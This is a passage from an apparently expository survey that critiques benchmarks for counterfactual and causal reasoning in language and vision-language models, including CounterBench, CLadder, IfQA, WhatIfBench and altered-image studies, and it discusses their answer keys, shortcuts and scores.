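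Although the answers are split evenly between "yes" and "no", the connecting words in the rules can still reveal the answer. If every rule between the removed event and the outcome has the form "A causes B" or "A and B together cause C", removing the event prevents everything that follows from it, so the answer must be "no". The answer can be "yes" only if the rules include "or" or "not". Balancing the answers for each combination of connecting words, as well as for each question type, would make this clue less useful.

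### What "X causes V1" leaves open

In the answer key, "X causes V1" means that V1 happens if X does and doesn't happen otherwise. In ordinary English, it means only that V1 happens if X does. For example, rain causes wet grass, but a sprinkler can wet the grass on a dry day.

CounterBench's standard introduction rules out unmentioned factors, such as the sprinkler. This makes the intended reading the most natural one but doesn't fully exclude others. The questions assume that events at the start of a chain can happen without a listed cause, so a reader could reasonably ask why V1 can't happen without one too.

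Dai and colleagues quote a question that uses made-up names for events. In it, Blaf causes Ziklo, and either one causes Trune. Trune leads to Vork, which leads to Lumbo. Blaf has a 20% chance of happening, and someone has observed Trune. The question asks whether Lumbo would have occurred without Ziklo.

On the intended reading, Ziklo never happens without Blaf, so Trune can only have happened if Blaf did. Without Ziklo, Blaf would still have caused Trune, so Lumbo would have occurred and the answer is "yes". If Ziklo could also happen on its own, Blaf might have been absent. Preventing Ziklo could then prevent Trune and Lumbo too, so the question has no definite answer.

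Dai and colleagues add that the wording could instead mean that someone first prevents Ziklo and then observes Trune. That is a different question, but the answer here is the same because Trune leads to Lumbo either way.

The fix is to write "V1 happens if and only if X happens". It is less natural, but CounterBench isn't trying to sound natural.

The backdoor questions have a different problem. In causal inference, a "backdoor" path connects the exposure to the outcome through a shared cause. Such paths distort comparisons, as when natural resistance to a disease made the harmful drug in Bareinboim and colleagues' example look helpful. Chen and colleagues say these questions test whether a model can distinguish real effects from the misleading correlations that backdoor paths create.

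The questions contain no correlations, though. In their template, V1 causes X, X and V1 together cause V2, and the chain continues from V2 to the outcome. The solver has every rule, so it doesn't need to estimate effects or adjust for confounding. Removing X removes V2 and everything after it, whether or not V1 happened.

A model that reasons backwards from effect to cause can still get questions with a shared cause wrong. In the Blaf question, Blaf causes both Ziklo and Trune. A model that infers from the absence of Ziklo that Blaf was also absent will answer "no", but the correct answer is "yes". This mistake is backtracking rather than confounding, and questions with an "or" in the right place can detect it.

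### CounterBench scores

Chen and colleagues tested ten models, all now long out of date. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 52.8%, barely above chance. A prompt that told it to draw the causal graph, identify the type of query and then calculate the answer raised this to 75.8%. Chen and colleagues traced most of the mistakes under this prompt to the inference steps rather than to the graph. Their own prompt, which added worked examples and a final check, raised the score to 89.4%.

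The scores of newer models are hard to interpret. Clarke and colleagues tested several with a prompt that asked for a one-word answer. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% without a reasoning phase and 50.3% with one, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.3% and 52.1%, respectively.

Dai and colleagues got much better results from much smaller models. Qwen3-4B scored 67.6% and Qwen3-32B scored 69.9%. Both teams also tested two of the same models. Olmo 3.1 32B scored 68.3% in one study and 50.4% in the other, while Olmo 3 7B scored 58.2% and 50.4%, respectively.

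So the result depends heavily on how the researchers ask. The one-word format probably hurts models that have no chance to work through the chain first, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 scored no better with a reasoning phase. A model that gives the same answer every time also scores 50%, and GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five question types in the original tests. Clarke and colleagues' table gives only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this happened again. These scores are poor evidence that the 2026 models can't follow a chain of nine events.

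### Is it a counterfactual if nothing is hidden?

When Vashishtha and colleagues complain that existing tests skip abduction, they mean this whole family of questions. If the text gives every rule and relevant fact, the solver has no background factors to infer. It only has to change one input and run the rules forward, as in an ordinary intervention question.

The Nuv question fits this description because it reports no observed event to use for abduction. But the objection doesn't apply to all of CounterBench. In the Blaf question, the solver has to infer from Trune that Blaf happened. A solver who skipped this step would give Blaf only a 20% chance of happening and conclude that Lumbo probably wouldn't occur without Ziklo.

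Vashishtha and colleagues' own benchmark uses short Python programs whose outputs always depend on a hidden value. One program takes an input x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is more than 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program returned 5 when x was 1. What would it have returned if x had been 20? (These particular inputs are an illustration.)

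The first step, abduction, finds r. Since x was not above 15, the program calculated r − 1 = 5, so r is 6. The intervention step changes x to 20 and keeps r at 6. In the prediction step, x is above 15 and r is not below 5, so the program returns 6 × 20 = 120. A solver that assumed r was 3 would get 23.

The matching intervention question uses the same program and inputs but gives r as 6, so the model only has to do the last two steps. If a model answers this version correctly but fails the one where r is hidden, it went wrong somewhere in recovering r.

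Many of the programs return only the remainder after a division, so more than one value of r can fit the observed output. If the example program returned the remainder after dividing by 3, the observed output would be 2, and r could be 3 or 6. The counterfactual output would be 2 or 0, and a complete answer lists both. Vashishtha and colleagues report how often a model finds exactly the right set of answers, and an F1 score, which gives partial credit.

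Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a few templates, which the researchers checked and used to generate the programs. The test set has 500 programs with simple if-else branches, 480 with longer branches, 575 with three hidden numbers, and 480 with while loops, which repeat a calculation until a condition fails.

### What the hidden number does to scores

The table gives the percentage of questions where the model found exactly the right set of answers.

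| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on worked solutions | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

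Every model did better when it could see the hidden numbers. Vashishtha and colleagues report that the accuracy of strong models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 25 to 40 percentage points when they could not. They also say that reasoning models were almost perfect on the intervention versions but got less than half of the counterfactual versions right. Their table supports the counterfactual figure only for programs with three hidden numbers. On the other three kinds of program, o4-mini got at least 74% exactly right.

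For the last two rows, the researchers trained small Qwen models only on programs with simple branches. They trained one version to imitate a stronger model's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. Both methods greatly improved scores on simple branches. Only reinforcement learning also improved scores on while loops, by a small amount (from 3.3% to 8.1%), and on word problems with a hidden quantity.

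The gap between the two versions of a question reflects arithmetic difficulty as well as abduction. Finding r means running a program backwards, which usually requires harder arithmetic than running it forwards, so a model could use the right method and still miscalculate.

Vashishtha and colleagues tried to separate the two by having o4-mini grade each solution's plan and calculations. Larger Qwen models calculated better but didn't plan better. The grading instructions partly build in this result, because a solution that starts by trying every possible r gets the lowest planning score. When r can only be a whole number from 2 to 8, trying all seven values and keeping those that fit is a valid way to do abduction.

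The word problems show how easily a careful design can allow a shortcut. In one, Ravi orders 6 catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off the food and an unknown service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. The task is to find what 11 trays would have cost. The intended solution first finds the fee. Six trays cost $350.88 after the discount, which leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would then cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, or $648.78. Multiplying the original total by 11/6 gives the same answer without finding the fee.

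But every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so dividing $353.88 by 6 and multiplying by 11 also gives $648.78, without using the price, the discount or the fee. A flat fee of $3 would prevent this shortcut, because the correct answer would be $646.28 while scaling would still give $648.78. Vashishtha and colleagues checked that changing the hidden amount changes the answer, but that check doesn't show whether a solver has to work out that amount.

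On these problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% with the fee revealed and 68.6% with it hidden. Dai and colleagues report the newest scores on the program questions, from tests of small and medium-sized open models on simple branches. Qwen3-32B reached an F1 score of 61.5, so the questions were still hard for models of that size in 2026.

### How far to trust a computed answer

Computing the answers avoids disputes about them, as long as the question in words matches the one the computer solved. The two can differ. Dai and colleagues read 50 CLadder questions and found 8 faulty, 5 of them because they were ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the question is whether a captain "negatively" affects a prisoner, which could mean making the prisoner worse off or making the prisoner's death less likely.

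They also found a plainly wrong answer. An event called uvzi has a 58% chance of happening in the 52% of cases with zuph, and a 23% chance in the rest. Its overall chance is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23, or about 41%, but the answer key lists it as more likely than not.

Dai and colleagues' count may be a little high, because at least one question they reject is answerable. In that question, jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and the chance of kwox is 3% with or without jyka. The task is to decide whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt. Dai and colleagues object that the question gives no probabilities for yupt. But it also rules out other causal relationships, so any effect of jyka on kwox has to pass through yupt. The overall effect is zero to the nearest percentage point, so the indirect effect is too, and the answer key's "no" is right.

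The wording is a problem even when the answer is correct. The candle question begins "Would the room is dark if not blowing out the candle". A person can work out what it means, but a model's score on such sentences may not carry over to a doctor's notes or a witness statement. The reason for a wrong answer is also sometimes unclear. A model may interpret the story in the alarm-clock question correctly but still answer wrongly because it lacks the formula for a natural indirect effect.

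Templates also leave patterns that a model can learn. Clarke and colleagues found that many of CLadder's questions about average effects list two probabilities first, and that comparing those two almost always gives the answer. In questions about whether two independent causes of the same event affect each other, the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not".

To test how well such patterns alone predict the answers, they trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as question length, the order of the probabilities and the presence of certain words. It got 87% of the questions right overall and about 81% of those on natural direct and indirect effects. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.7% overall. CLadder has been public since 2023, so recent models may well have learned the same patterns in training.

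Clarke and colleagues conclude that this is the most likely explanation for the high scores. They also removed the description of the causal graph from the questions, and five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

This is strong evidence against reading the overall score as a measure of causal reasoning, but CLadder's single-case counterfactual questions, like the one about the candle, are an exception that matters for query pairs. The random forest scored 48.6% on them, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.1% without a reasoning phase and 94.0% with one. The shortcuts available to the forest don't explain GPT-5.5's scores, and a model relying on a memorised pattern shouldn't need to reason at length before using it.

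Clarke and colleagues report that the forest, after training on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, well above every GPT model they tested. It isn't clear what the forest learned from CLadder that carried over, because CounterBench's questions most resemble the CLadder type on which it had failed. The word "or" is one of its features, and it may have learned the link between "or" and the answer "yes".

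Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generating program private, or at least reporting how well a simple classifier does after training on the public questions. Asking for a number would also help, because it is harder to guess. A guess is right half the time when the question is whether the husband, through his effect on his wife, makes the alarm more likely to ring, but it would rarely match the numerical answer of −25 percentage points. Dai and colleagues' own benchmark asks for numbers, and GPT-5.4-mini got only 35% of its questions on natural indirect effects right.

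## Writing pairs from everyday situations and documents

A person or a language model has to write the correct answers to questions that no equation can solve, such as how a hospital would react to a surgeon's odd decision or which team a basketball player would have joined if a deal had fallen through. These answers depend on the writer's assumptions, which readers may not share.

Four text benchmarks deal with this in different ways. CRASS is the source of the treasure chest question. In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) built TimeTravel from five-sentence stories. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected questions about Wikipedia passages for *IfQA*. The task in *CLOMO* (2023) is to edit an argument.

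| Benchmark | What changes | What stays fixed | Who decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS | One event, usually by supposing that it didn't happen | Everything else, though the question doesn't list it | An answer key that people have validated |
| TimeTravel | The second sentence of the story | The first sentence, and as much of the ending as possible | A crowdworker who rewrites the ending |
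| IfQA | One fact in the passage | Other facts, in the passage and in the world | The crowdworker who wrote the question, with at least one other checking |
| CLOMO | The premise that goes with the argument | The logical relation between premise and argument | Whoever checks the edited argument, since many edits could work |

CRASS gets clear answers by keeping its changes small. For example, few readers would dispute that a chest stays closed if nobody opens it. But when the change cancels an event, a model can often guess the answer by choosing the opposite of what happened.

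CLOMO differs from the other three because no event changes. The relation between the premise and the argument might be that the premise is a necessary assumption or that it weakens the argument. In the gasoline example, Yang and colleagues describe an edit that changes "fully responsible" to "partly leads". CLOMO tests whether a model understands what an argument depends on, rather than whether it can work out the consequences of an event.

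### Rewriting a story

To make a TimeTravel item, one crowdworker rewrites the second sentence of a story so that at least one of the last three sentences no longer fits. Another worker then edits the ending as little as possible so the story makes sense again. In one story, Pierre loves Halloween, decides to be a vampire and gets a black cape. When the new second sentence has him decide to be a werewolf, the edited ending gives him a brown sweater instead. Qin and colleagues collected 29,849 of these rewritten endings.

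The instruction to make minimal edits is meant to preserve everything the change doesn't affect, but it can also influence what happens in the story. In another item, Alec buys his daughter blocks with letters on them, and she uses them to make words. One sentence is then changed so that Alec can't afford new blocks. The simplest consequence is that she gets none, but then the writer would have to replace the whole ending. In the reference answer, Alec makes the blocks himself, and the rest of the ending stays almost the same.

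Scoring is harder still. A common method is BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a model's text shares with a reference text. Qin and colleagues found that BLEU had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of whether an ending kept to the original plot, but −0.18 with ratings of whether it respected the change.

Copying explains much of this. An early GPT model trained on the human endings got a BLEU score of 80, while the human endings got 65. Yet its endings got the lowest rating of the 14 models for respecting the change, 1.46 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.52 for the human endings. A related model had to rewrite a story about a boy who trips over another player in a soccer match so that the boy takes up the guitar. In its version, he trips over the guitar and then plays "the best song of his life".

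TimeTravel is still in use. *DTO* (2026) trains models on it with the same aim of producing an ending close to the human-written one.

### Questions about Wikipedia passages

IfQA has more than 3,800 questions written by 188 crowdworkers, and the best of them have answers that follow from known facts. One of these is about which mountain would be the world's highest if Everest lost 300 metres. Everest would then stand at 8,548 metres, below K2 at 8,611, so the answer is K2. A model has to find both heights, subtract 300 metres from Everest's and compare the result with K2's.

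Many of the other questions take less work to answer. Yu and colleagues looked for passages with words such as "because" and "originally", which made questions easier to write. One passage gives the dates for which the Tokyo Olympics were "originally scheduled", and the question is when they would have started without Covid-19. Another describes how scientists "originally regarded" a dinosaur, and the question is how they would have classified it without a later analysis. A model can answer both by copying what comes after "originally". About 75% of all answers appear word for word in the passage.

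Some of the expected answers are doubtful. One question is which team LeBron James would have played for in 2018–19 if he had not been traded to the Los Angeles Lakers. The expected answer is his old team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. But James was not traded; according to the passage, he left his contract with Cleveland and became a free agent before he agreed to join the Lakers. If that earlier decision stays fixed, he could have signed with any team. The expected answer is correct only if the reader backtracks by also undoing his decision to leave.

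Another question is about a video game that came out in North America in 1999 and in Europe in 2001. The premise is that the North American release came "at the same time as" the European one, and the model must give the year of the European release. Yu and colleagues accept 1999 and treat 2001 as a failure of counterfactual reasoning. But the wording doesn't make clear which date is the exposure. It can just as easily mean that the North American release moved to match the European one, in which case 2001 is right.

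In 2023, GPT-3 got about 27% of the answers exactly right from memory and 46% with retrieved Wikipedia passages. Wang and colleagues report that six leading models from 2026 scored between 90% and 93%. These models can produce the answers that crowdworkers expect, but the scores don't show how often they do so by recalling the original plan or the previous team. Fictitious versions of the passages would make such recall less useful.

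### Asking for a richer change

To get beyond questions that only cancel an event, *METER* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a paragraph and a cause-effect pair from it, and asked for a change that is "specific and imaginative, not just a simple negation". For example, the model could alter the timing, intensity or method of the cause. It then wrote the correct answer and four wrong options. Human annotators edited and filtered the results, leaving 4,145 paragraphs with three questions each: one about a stated cause or effect, one about an intervention and one counterfactual.

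A specific change gives the exposure a clear second value, as "physiotherapy" did in the surgeon's story. But the more unusual the change, the less likely the paragraph is to contain enough information to work out the result.

One METER paragraph is about Aimery of Cyprus. Envoys from Henry VI, the Holy Roman Emperor, landed in Cyprus in April or May 1196, and Aimery may have taken the title of king around then. Pope Celestine called him king in a letter that December. A counterfactual question about this paragraph is what would have happened if the Pope had addressed him only as "Lord of Cyprus".

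The official answer is that Aimery would have had to offer greater concessions to the island's new Catholic archdiocese to secure his legitimacy. One of the wrong options is that he would immediately have sought a royal title from Henry VI. The paragraph doesn't establish which answer is right. It doesn't mention any concessions from Aimery, but it does mention Henry's envoys.

The cause-effect pair behind this question is also wrong. According to the paragraph, Aimery may have become king in the spring "because" the Pope was already calling him king in a December letter. The "because" introduces a historian's evidence for the date, since a letter can't cause something that happened months earlier. METER's first question about the paragraph uses the letter as the cause. A model gets no credit for picking the more sensible option, that Aimery's new title led the Pope to call him king.

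METER's safeguard against recall may have let this mistake through. METER showed three models each pair of events without the paragraph and kept only the pairs that all three judged to have no causal link. This removes pairs with a familiar causal link, but a pair that was never causal will pass easily.

Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 94% of the questions about stated causes and effects, but only 73% of the counterfactual ones. On a sample of 100 items, people averaged 96% and 91%. Most of the counterfactual questions must therefore have an answer that careful readers can find, so faulty items probably don't explain the whole gap between models and people. They may explain some of it, because in about half of its counterfactual errors, Gemini 3 Flash chose an option that METER labels as unsupported by the paragraph, and that label also fits the official answer to the Aimery item.

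### Which facts stay fixed

Even a good passage leaves out a lot. For example, a reader given the supposition "if Oswald had not shot Kennedy" has to decide why he didn't. If Oswald had changed his mind, the motorcade would have driven on. If the police had caught him with a rifle that morning, they might have called the motorcade off. The reader also has to decide whether anyone else was ready to shoot, and whether Kennedy's route and security stay the same.

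Raghavan and colleagues settle these points by imagining an intervention that "miraculously" stops Oswald and leaves the background unchanged. That is enough to answer their own question, whether Kennedy would have lived through the day, but not whether he would have won the 1964 election, which depends on a year of events that no short passage could describe.

Everyday stories have the same problem. In one of Raghavan and colleagues' items, the narrator is going to a temple for a morning ceremony, hears that parking nearby fills up early, and leaves home before sunrise. The task is to rewrite the story as if there were plenty of parking all morning. GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise, which counts as an error because, according to the explanation, a morning ceremony requires an early start anyway. But the story gives no reason for leaving before sunrise, and a reader could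 reasonably think it was the parking.

The simplest remedy is to state the missing fact. The added sentences below are illustrations, and each gives the story a different correct answer.

| Sentence added to the story | Would the narrator have left before sunrise if there had been plenty of parking? |
|---|---|
| "I had to help set up at dawn, so I would have left then anyway." | Yes |
| "I left that early only to get a parking space." | No |
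| None | Cannot be determined |

The factual query is whether the narrator left before sunrise, and the answer is "yes" each time. A model that never changes the departure time gets only the first counterfactual query right, and one that always changes it gets only the second right.

Another remedy, also used in the table, is to allow "cannot be determined" as an answer. All three versions have to include this option, since offering it only where it is correct would give the answer away. It would also be the correct answer to the LeBron James question, unless the passage added that Cleveland had made him the only other offer.

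### Measuring agreement

Designers can find missing facts by asking several people to answer each question without seeing the answer key. If they disagree, the item needs another sentence or doesn't belong in the benchmark.

IfQA used a weaker check. A second worker saw the first worker's answer and judged whether it was correct, and a third joined only if the second gave a different answer. A worker who sees "Cavaliers" may accept it without thinking about free agency. METER's annotators had agreement scores of 0.71 on editing and 0.75 on filtering, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were reviewing finished drafts, which is easier than arriving at the same answer independently.

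For each story, Raghavan and colleagues list the facts that should change and the facts that should not, and any rewrite that follows both lists can pass. Even so, when three experts judged 100 rewrites, they all agreed on only 65, and their agreement score was 0.5.

Claude Opus 4.7 judged the rewrites for the full benchmark. It agreed with the majority of the experts on 77 of the same 100 rewrites. Raghavan and colleagues' reported precision and recall imply that the experts accepted 67 rewrites and the model accepted 48. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, the model rejected a rewrite that the experts had accepted.

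Raghavan and colleagues attribute some of this to specialist knowledge and grammatical rules that the human judges may have lacked. They may be right, but the scores are still uncertain. GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 54% on the benchmark, and a panel of people might have scored them much higher.

### Questions with no single answer

Some what-if questions would lose their point if they were narrowed to one answer. Wang and colleagues' WhatIfBench leaves such questions open. The team gathered 611 candidates from sites such as Quora, AlternateHistory and *xkcd What If*. They rejected 64% of these, often because they lacked a clear supposition or enough context, and kept 220, revising more than half of those they kept. Of the 220, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two.

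GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two ways. It first breaks the answer into claims and the links between them, then judges whether the answer explicitly supports each causal link. The process score is the share of causal links that are supported. It then rates the answer from 1 to 10 on each criterion in a rubric written for that question. The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores, each out of 100. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62, from a process score of 65.94 and a rubric score of 63.31. Claude Opus 4.7 followed with 59.11, and GLM-5.1 came last with 51.99.

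One question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. A model answered that the military effect would have been modest and the social effect much larger. The answer received ratings of 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, for a rubric score of 50.

The answer received a 3 because it did not explain what earlier change in American society would have led the armed forces to accept women. But the question already supposes that they did, and its most natural reading is about what would have followed. To get full marks, a model has to backtrack to the causes of that acceptance. Another criterion rewards comparisons with Soviet women pilots. The prompt's only instruction was to answer "carefully and directly", which gave no indication that the grading would reward either.

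A rubric score therefore measures how well an answer covers the points that the rubric's writers considered important. There is good evidence that model judges apply the rubrics consistently. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the ranking stayed the same and no final score moved by more than 1.6 points. The final scores correlated at 0.83 with human judgements, compared with 0.94 between human judges. Answers that only restated the question got about 6 points out of 100, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers barely changed its score.

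None of these checks shows that the rubrics contain the right criteria, and two judges who use the same rubric will both miss whatever it leaves out. The process score also doesn't measure whether a causal claim is true of the real world, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Its judge checks only whether the answer clearly expresses a link, so a model can earn full credit for a false causal claim if it states the claim plainly.

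The six models also rank in nearly the same order on WhatIfBench as on a general index of AI ability, with a correlation of 0.94. Six models are too few to prove much, but the benchmark may largely measure a general skill at writing thorough explanations.

Among WhatIfBench answers that scored below 60, 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30% to 39% of the other models' drifted away from the supposition. This is the result most relevant to recall, because a model that drifts may be answering from recalled facts about the real world. It may also have misread the question or invented a different scenario, and WhatIfBench has no factual queries that would help to distinguish these causes.

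A designer could make a query pair from the pilots question by narrowing it. Suppose a squadron has 20 single-seat aircraft, 15 male pilots and 8 female pilots, and sends as many aircraft as it can into combat. A rule bars the women from combat, so 15 aircraft fly. Without the rule, 20 would have flown. A model that adds all 8 women to the 15 men gets 23, which is more than the number of aircraft. This pair is easy to mark, but it leaves out everything about American society that made the original question interesting.

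## Building pairs from still images

A photograph can replace the written passage in a query pair. The model can then count the pilots or aircraft in the picture instead of reading how many there are. It can fail either by misreading the picture or by reading it correctly and then working out the wrong consequence.

Some benchmark designers keep the image and change the question, some change the image, and some have a model generate an image of what would have happened.

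### Keeping the picture and changing the question

C-VQA, the source of the plate and red sandal questions, uses the same image for both questions in a pair. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues built it for *What If the TV Was Off?* (2023) by taking photographs and questions from an older dataset and adding a supposition to each question. C-VQA has 3,144 query pairs of three types.

| Type | Pairs | Factual query | Counterfactual query |
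|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | 1,150 | How many sinks are there? (2) | How many if someone added two more? (4) |
| Indirect counting | 864 | How many cats are there? | How many if the TV was off? (fewer, because one is on the screen) |
| Yes or no | 1,130 | Is the ground wet? (no) | Would it be wet if it was raining? (yes) |

Direct counting needs almost no causal inference. As with the plate question, a model only has to count the objects and then add or subtract, without inferring any background factor. Asking how many birds there would be if a cat came along would require causal knowledge, but the photograph wouldn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

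The TV question does have a causal step. The exposure is whether the TV is on, the mediator is the picture on its screen, and the outcome is the number of visible cats. A model has to notice which cats are on the screen and know that the screen goes dark when the TV is off, and then it only has to count the cats that would still be visible.

A more serious weakness is that a yes-or-no question can sometimes be answered from its wording alone. ChatGPT wrote most of these questions without seeing the photographs. Zhang and colleagues had it reverse the original answer and then invent a supposition that would make the new answer true. They gave it eight examples to imitate, all of which can be answered without the photograph, such as whether some vegetables would be cooked if they were raw and whether the sky would be clear if it was cloudy. People later removed questions unrelated to the picture,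 but this check could miss questions that are about the picture and can still be answered without it.

Because the answers reverse by design, a model that ignores the supposition will get more counterfactual queries wrong the more accurately it analyses the images. This probably explains the result for ViperGPT, a system that writes a short program to analyse each picture. It answered 95.0% of the factual yes-or-no queries correctly but only 28.2% of the counterfactual ones, far below chance. Zhang and colleagues read some of its programs and found that they misrepresented the supposition or left it out.

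The table gives the percentage of correct answers to factual and then counterfactual queries. All these models are long out of date.

| Model | Direct counting | Indirect counting | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | 83.8 → 71.4 | 78.6 → 30.2 | 95.0 → 28.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.1 → 30.7 | 69.2 → 29.4 | 88.1 → 49.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 43.4 → 32.3 | 49.1 → 37.5 | 77.8 → 75.1 |
| LLaVA-13B | 31.2 → 31.2 | 38.3 → 31.4 | 67.3 → 64.3 |
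| GPT-4V (10% sample) | 50.4 → 14.6 | 56.8 → 40.7 | 65.9 → 48.0 |

ViperGPT lost 12 points on direct counting, where its program only has to count and add, but 48 points on indirect counting. GPT-4V did better on indirect counterfactual queries than on direct ones, which is unexpected if the indirect ones need more reasoning. However, the answers to indirect queries are more often 0, 1 or 2, which makes them easier to guess, and the GPT-4V sample was small.

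LLaVA-13B scored 31.2% on both factual and counterfactual queries in direct counting, but Zhang and colleagues found that it often got the counterfactual query right and the factual one wrong. A model that can't count the sinks in a picture has no sound way to work out how many there would be with two more, so many of those correct answers were probably luck.

CFMM, a 2024 benchmark, also keeps the picture and adds a supposition to the question. According to *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), people labelled CFMM's questions by hand, which avoids the problem of a question writer that can't see the photographs.

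### Changing the picture

A designer can also change the picture itself. Le, Lal and Howard (2023) did this on a large scale in *COCO-Counterfactuals* by changing a detail in a caption and generating a picture for each version. In one pair, a black ball sits next to a glass of milk in the original caption and next to a glass of water in the new one.

COCO-Counterfactuals started with 25,014 captions and generated 2.45 million candidate pairs of pictures. Automatic filtering left one pair for each of 17,410 captions. Human judges matched 67% of the pictures made from a changed caption to that caption, 18% to the original caption, 11% to neither and 4% to both. If a benchmark took its answer key from the captions, a model that identified every picture correctly could still be marked wrong on about a third of the changed pictures.

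Three later studies used images that conflict with what a model learned in training. The pairs above don't do this, because a glass of water is as ordinary as a glass of milk. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element of familiar things. They gave birds a third leg and dogs a fifth, added a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, with the usual number of parts on an object in one picture and an unusual number in the other, such as four ears on a rabbit. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured and resized objects to produce images such as blue strawberries and flies bigger than strawberries.

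| Study | What changed | Correct on original pictures | Correct on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Number of legs, stripes, pieces and so on | 100% | 17% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Number of parts | 92% | 50% |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Colour | 82–87% | 82–84% |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Relative size | 88–98% | 82–94% |

The 17% is an average over seven kinds of picture and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is a little too high because half of the optical illusions, one of the seven kinds, were unaltered. Counting only the altered illusions lowers the average to about 13%. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later, averaged 31%. It got 85% of the chess questions right but only 5% of those about animals' legs.

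About three quarters of the five models' answers matched the familiar value. Alzahrani and colleagues found the same pattern in 16 newer models, where 77% of the errors on altered pictures gave the usual number. They argue that plain miscounting would produce a wider spread of wrong answers. The argument is only partly convincing, because a model that miscounts a dog's five legs by one has an even chance of saying four. But miscounting doesn't easily explain why models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part missing, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

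People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the originals but 47.5% on the altered ones. The best model on the altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for these tests. Turning it on for four of the open models raised their average by only 3.8 points. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered helped about as much.

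Golovanevsky and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. Their three small models named the colour of a blue strawberry almost as reliably as that of a red one, and many of the remaining errors were debatable choices between shades, such as gold or orange. The models went wrong when asked what colour *most* strawberries are, an answer that a single odd picture should not change. They got 84% to 87% of these questions right with a normal picture, but only 38% to 47% with a recoloured one.

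So models sometimes answer from the image rather than from memory. The type of change probably matters a great deal, because a new colour covers the whole object, while a fourth stripe is only a small detail. Vo and colleagues found that models did much worse on car logos, which take up little of the picture, than on shoe logos. The two questions about strawberries also make a useful control, since recolouring the picture should change the answer to only one of them.

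### Why an altered picture is not a counterfactual query

None of these studies tests whether a model can infer the effect of a change. "How many legs does this animal have?" is a factual query even when the picture shows five legs, because the model can count them without supposing anything.

The altered picture also leaves out the consequences of the change. Alzahrani and colleagues deliberately kept the background, lighting and viewpoint the same and edited only the parts to be counted. This is good practice for testing perception, but it would be a mistake in a counterfactual. Suppose a photograph shows a three-legged stool with a cup of tea on it. If an editor erases one leg and changes nothing else, the picture shows a two-legged stool standing upright with the tea still on top. Without that leg, the real stool would have fallen over and spilled the tea.

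A counterfactual query would show the original photograph of tea on a three-legged stool and ask where the tea would be if someone had removed a leg. A model could answer this correctly and still count three legs on the stool in the edited picture. It could also count the two legs correctly but fail to predict that a two-legged stool falls over.

The altered pictures are still useful for writing query pairs because they show that a correct factual answer about a familiar object is weak evidence that a model used the picture. A model can answer from memory that a dog has four legs. Memory helps less when the pair starts from a picture of a dog with three legs or a table with seven plates.

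### Drawing the result

Another way to test for the fallen stool is to have the model draw it. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, did this with CF-World, a benchmark for models that make pictures from text. It has 1,092 groups of three prompts. An apple can illustrate how a group works:

- the factual prompt describes an apple coming loose from a branch;
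- the explicit prompt adds that gravity pulls upwards, and states that the apple rises into the sky;
- the implicit prompt says that gravity pulls upwards and an apple comes loose, but leaves the model to work out where it goes.

The counterfactual changes a law of nature rather than a single event, so there are no background factors to infer, as with arithmetic in a new number base. But the implicit prompt still requires the model to work out a consequence of the change, while the explicit prompt states that consequence and tests whether the model can draw it.

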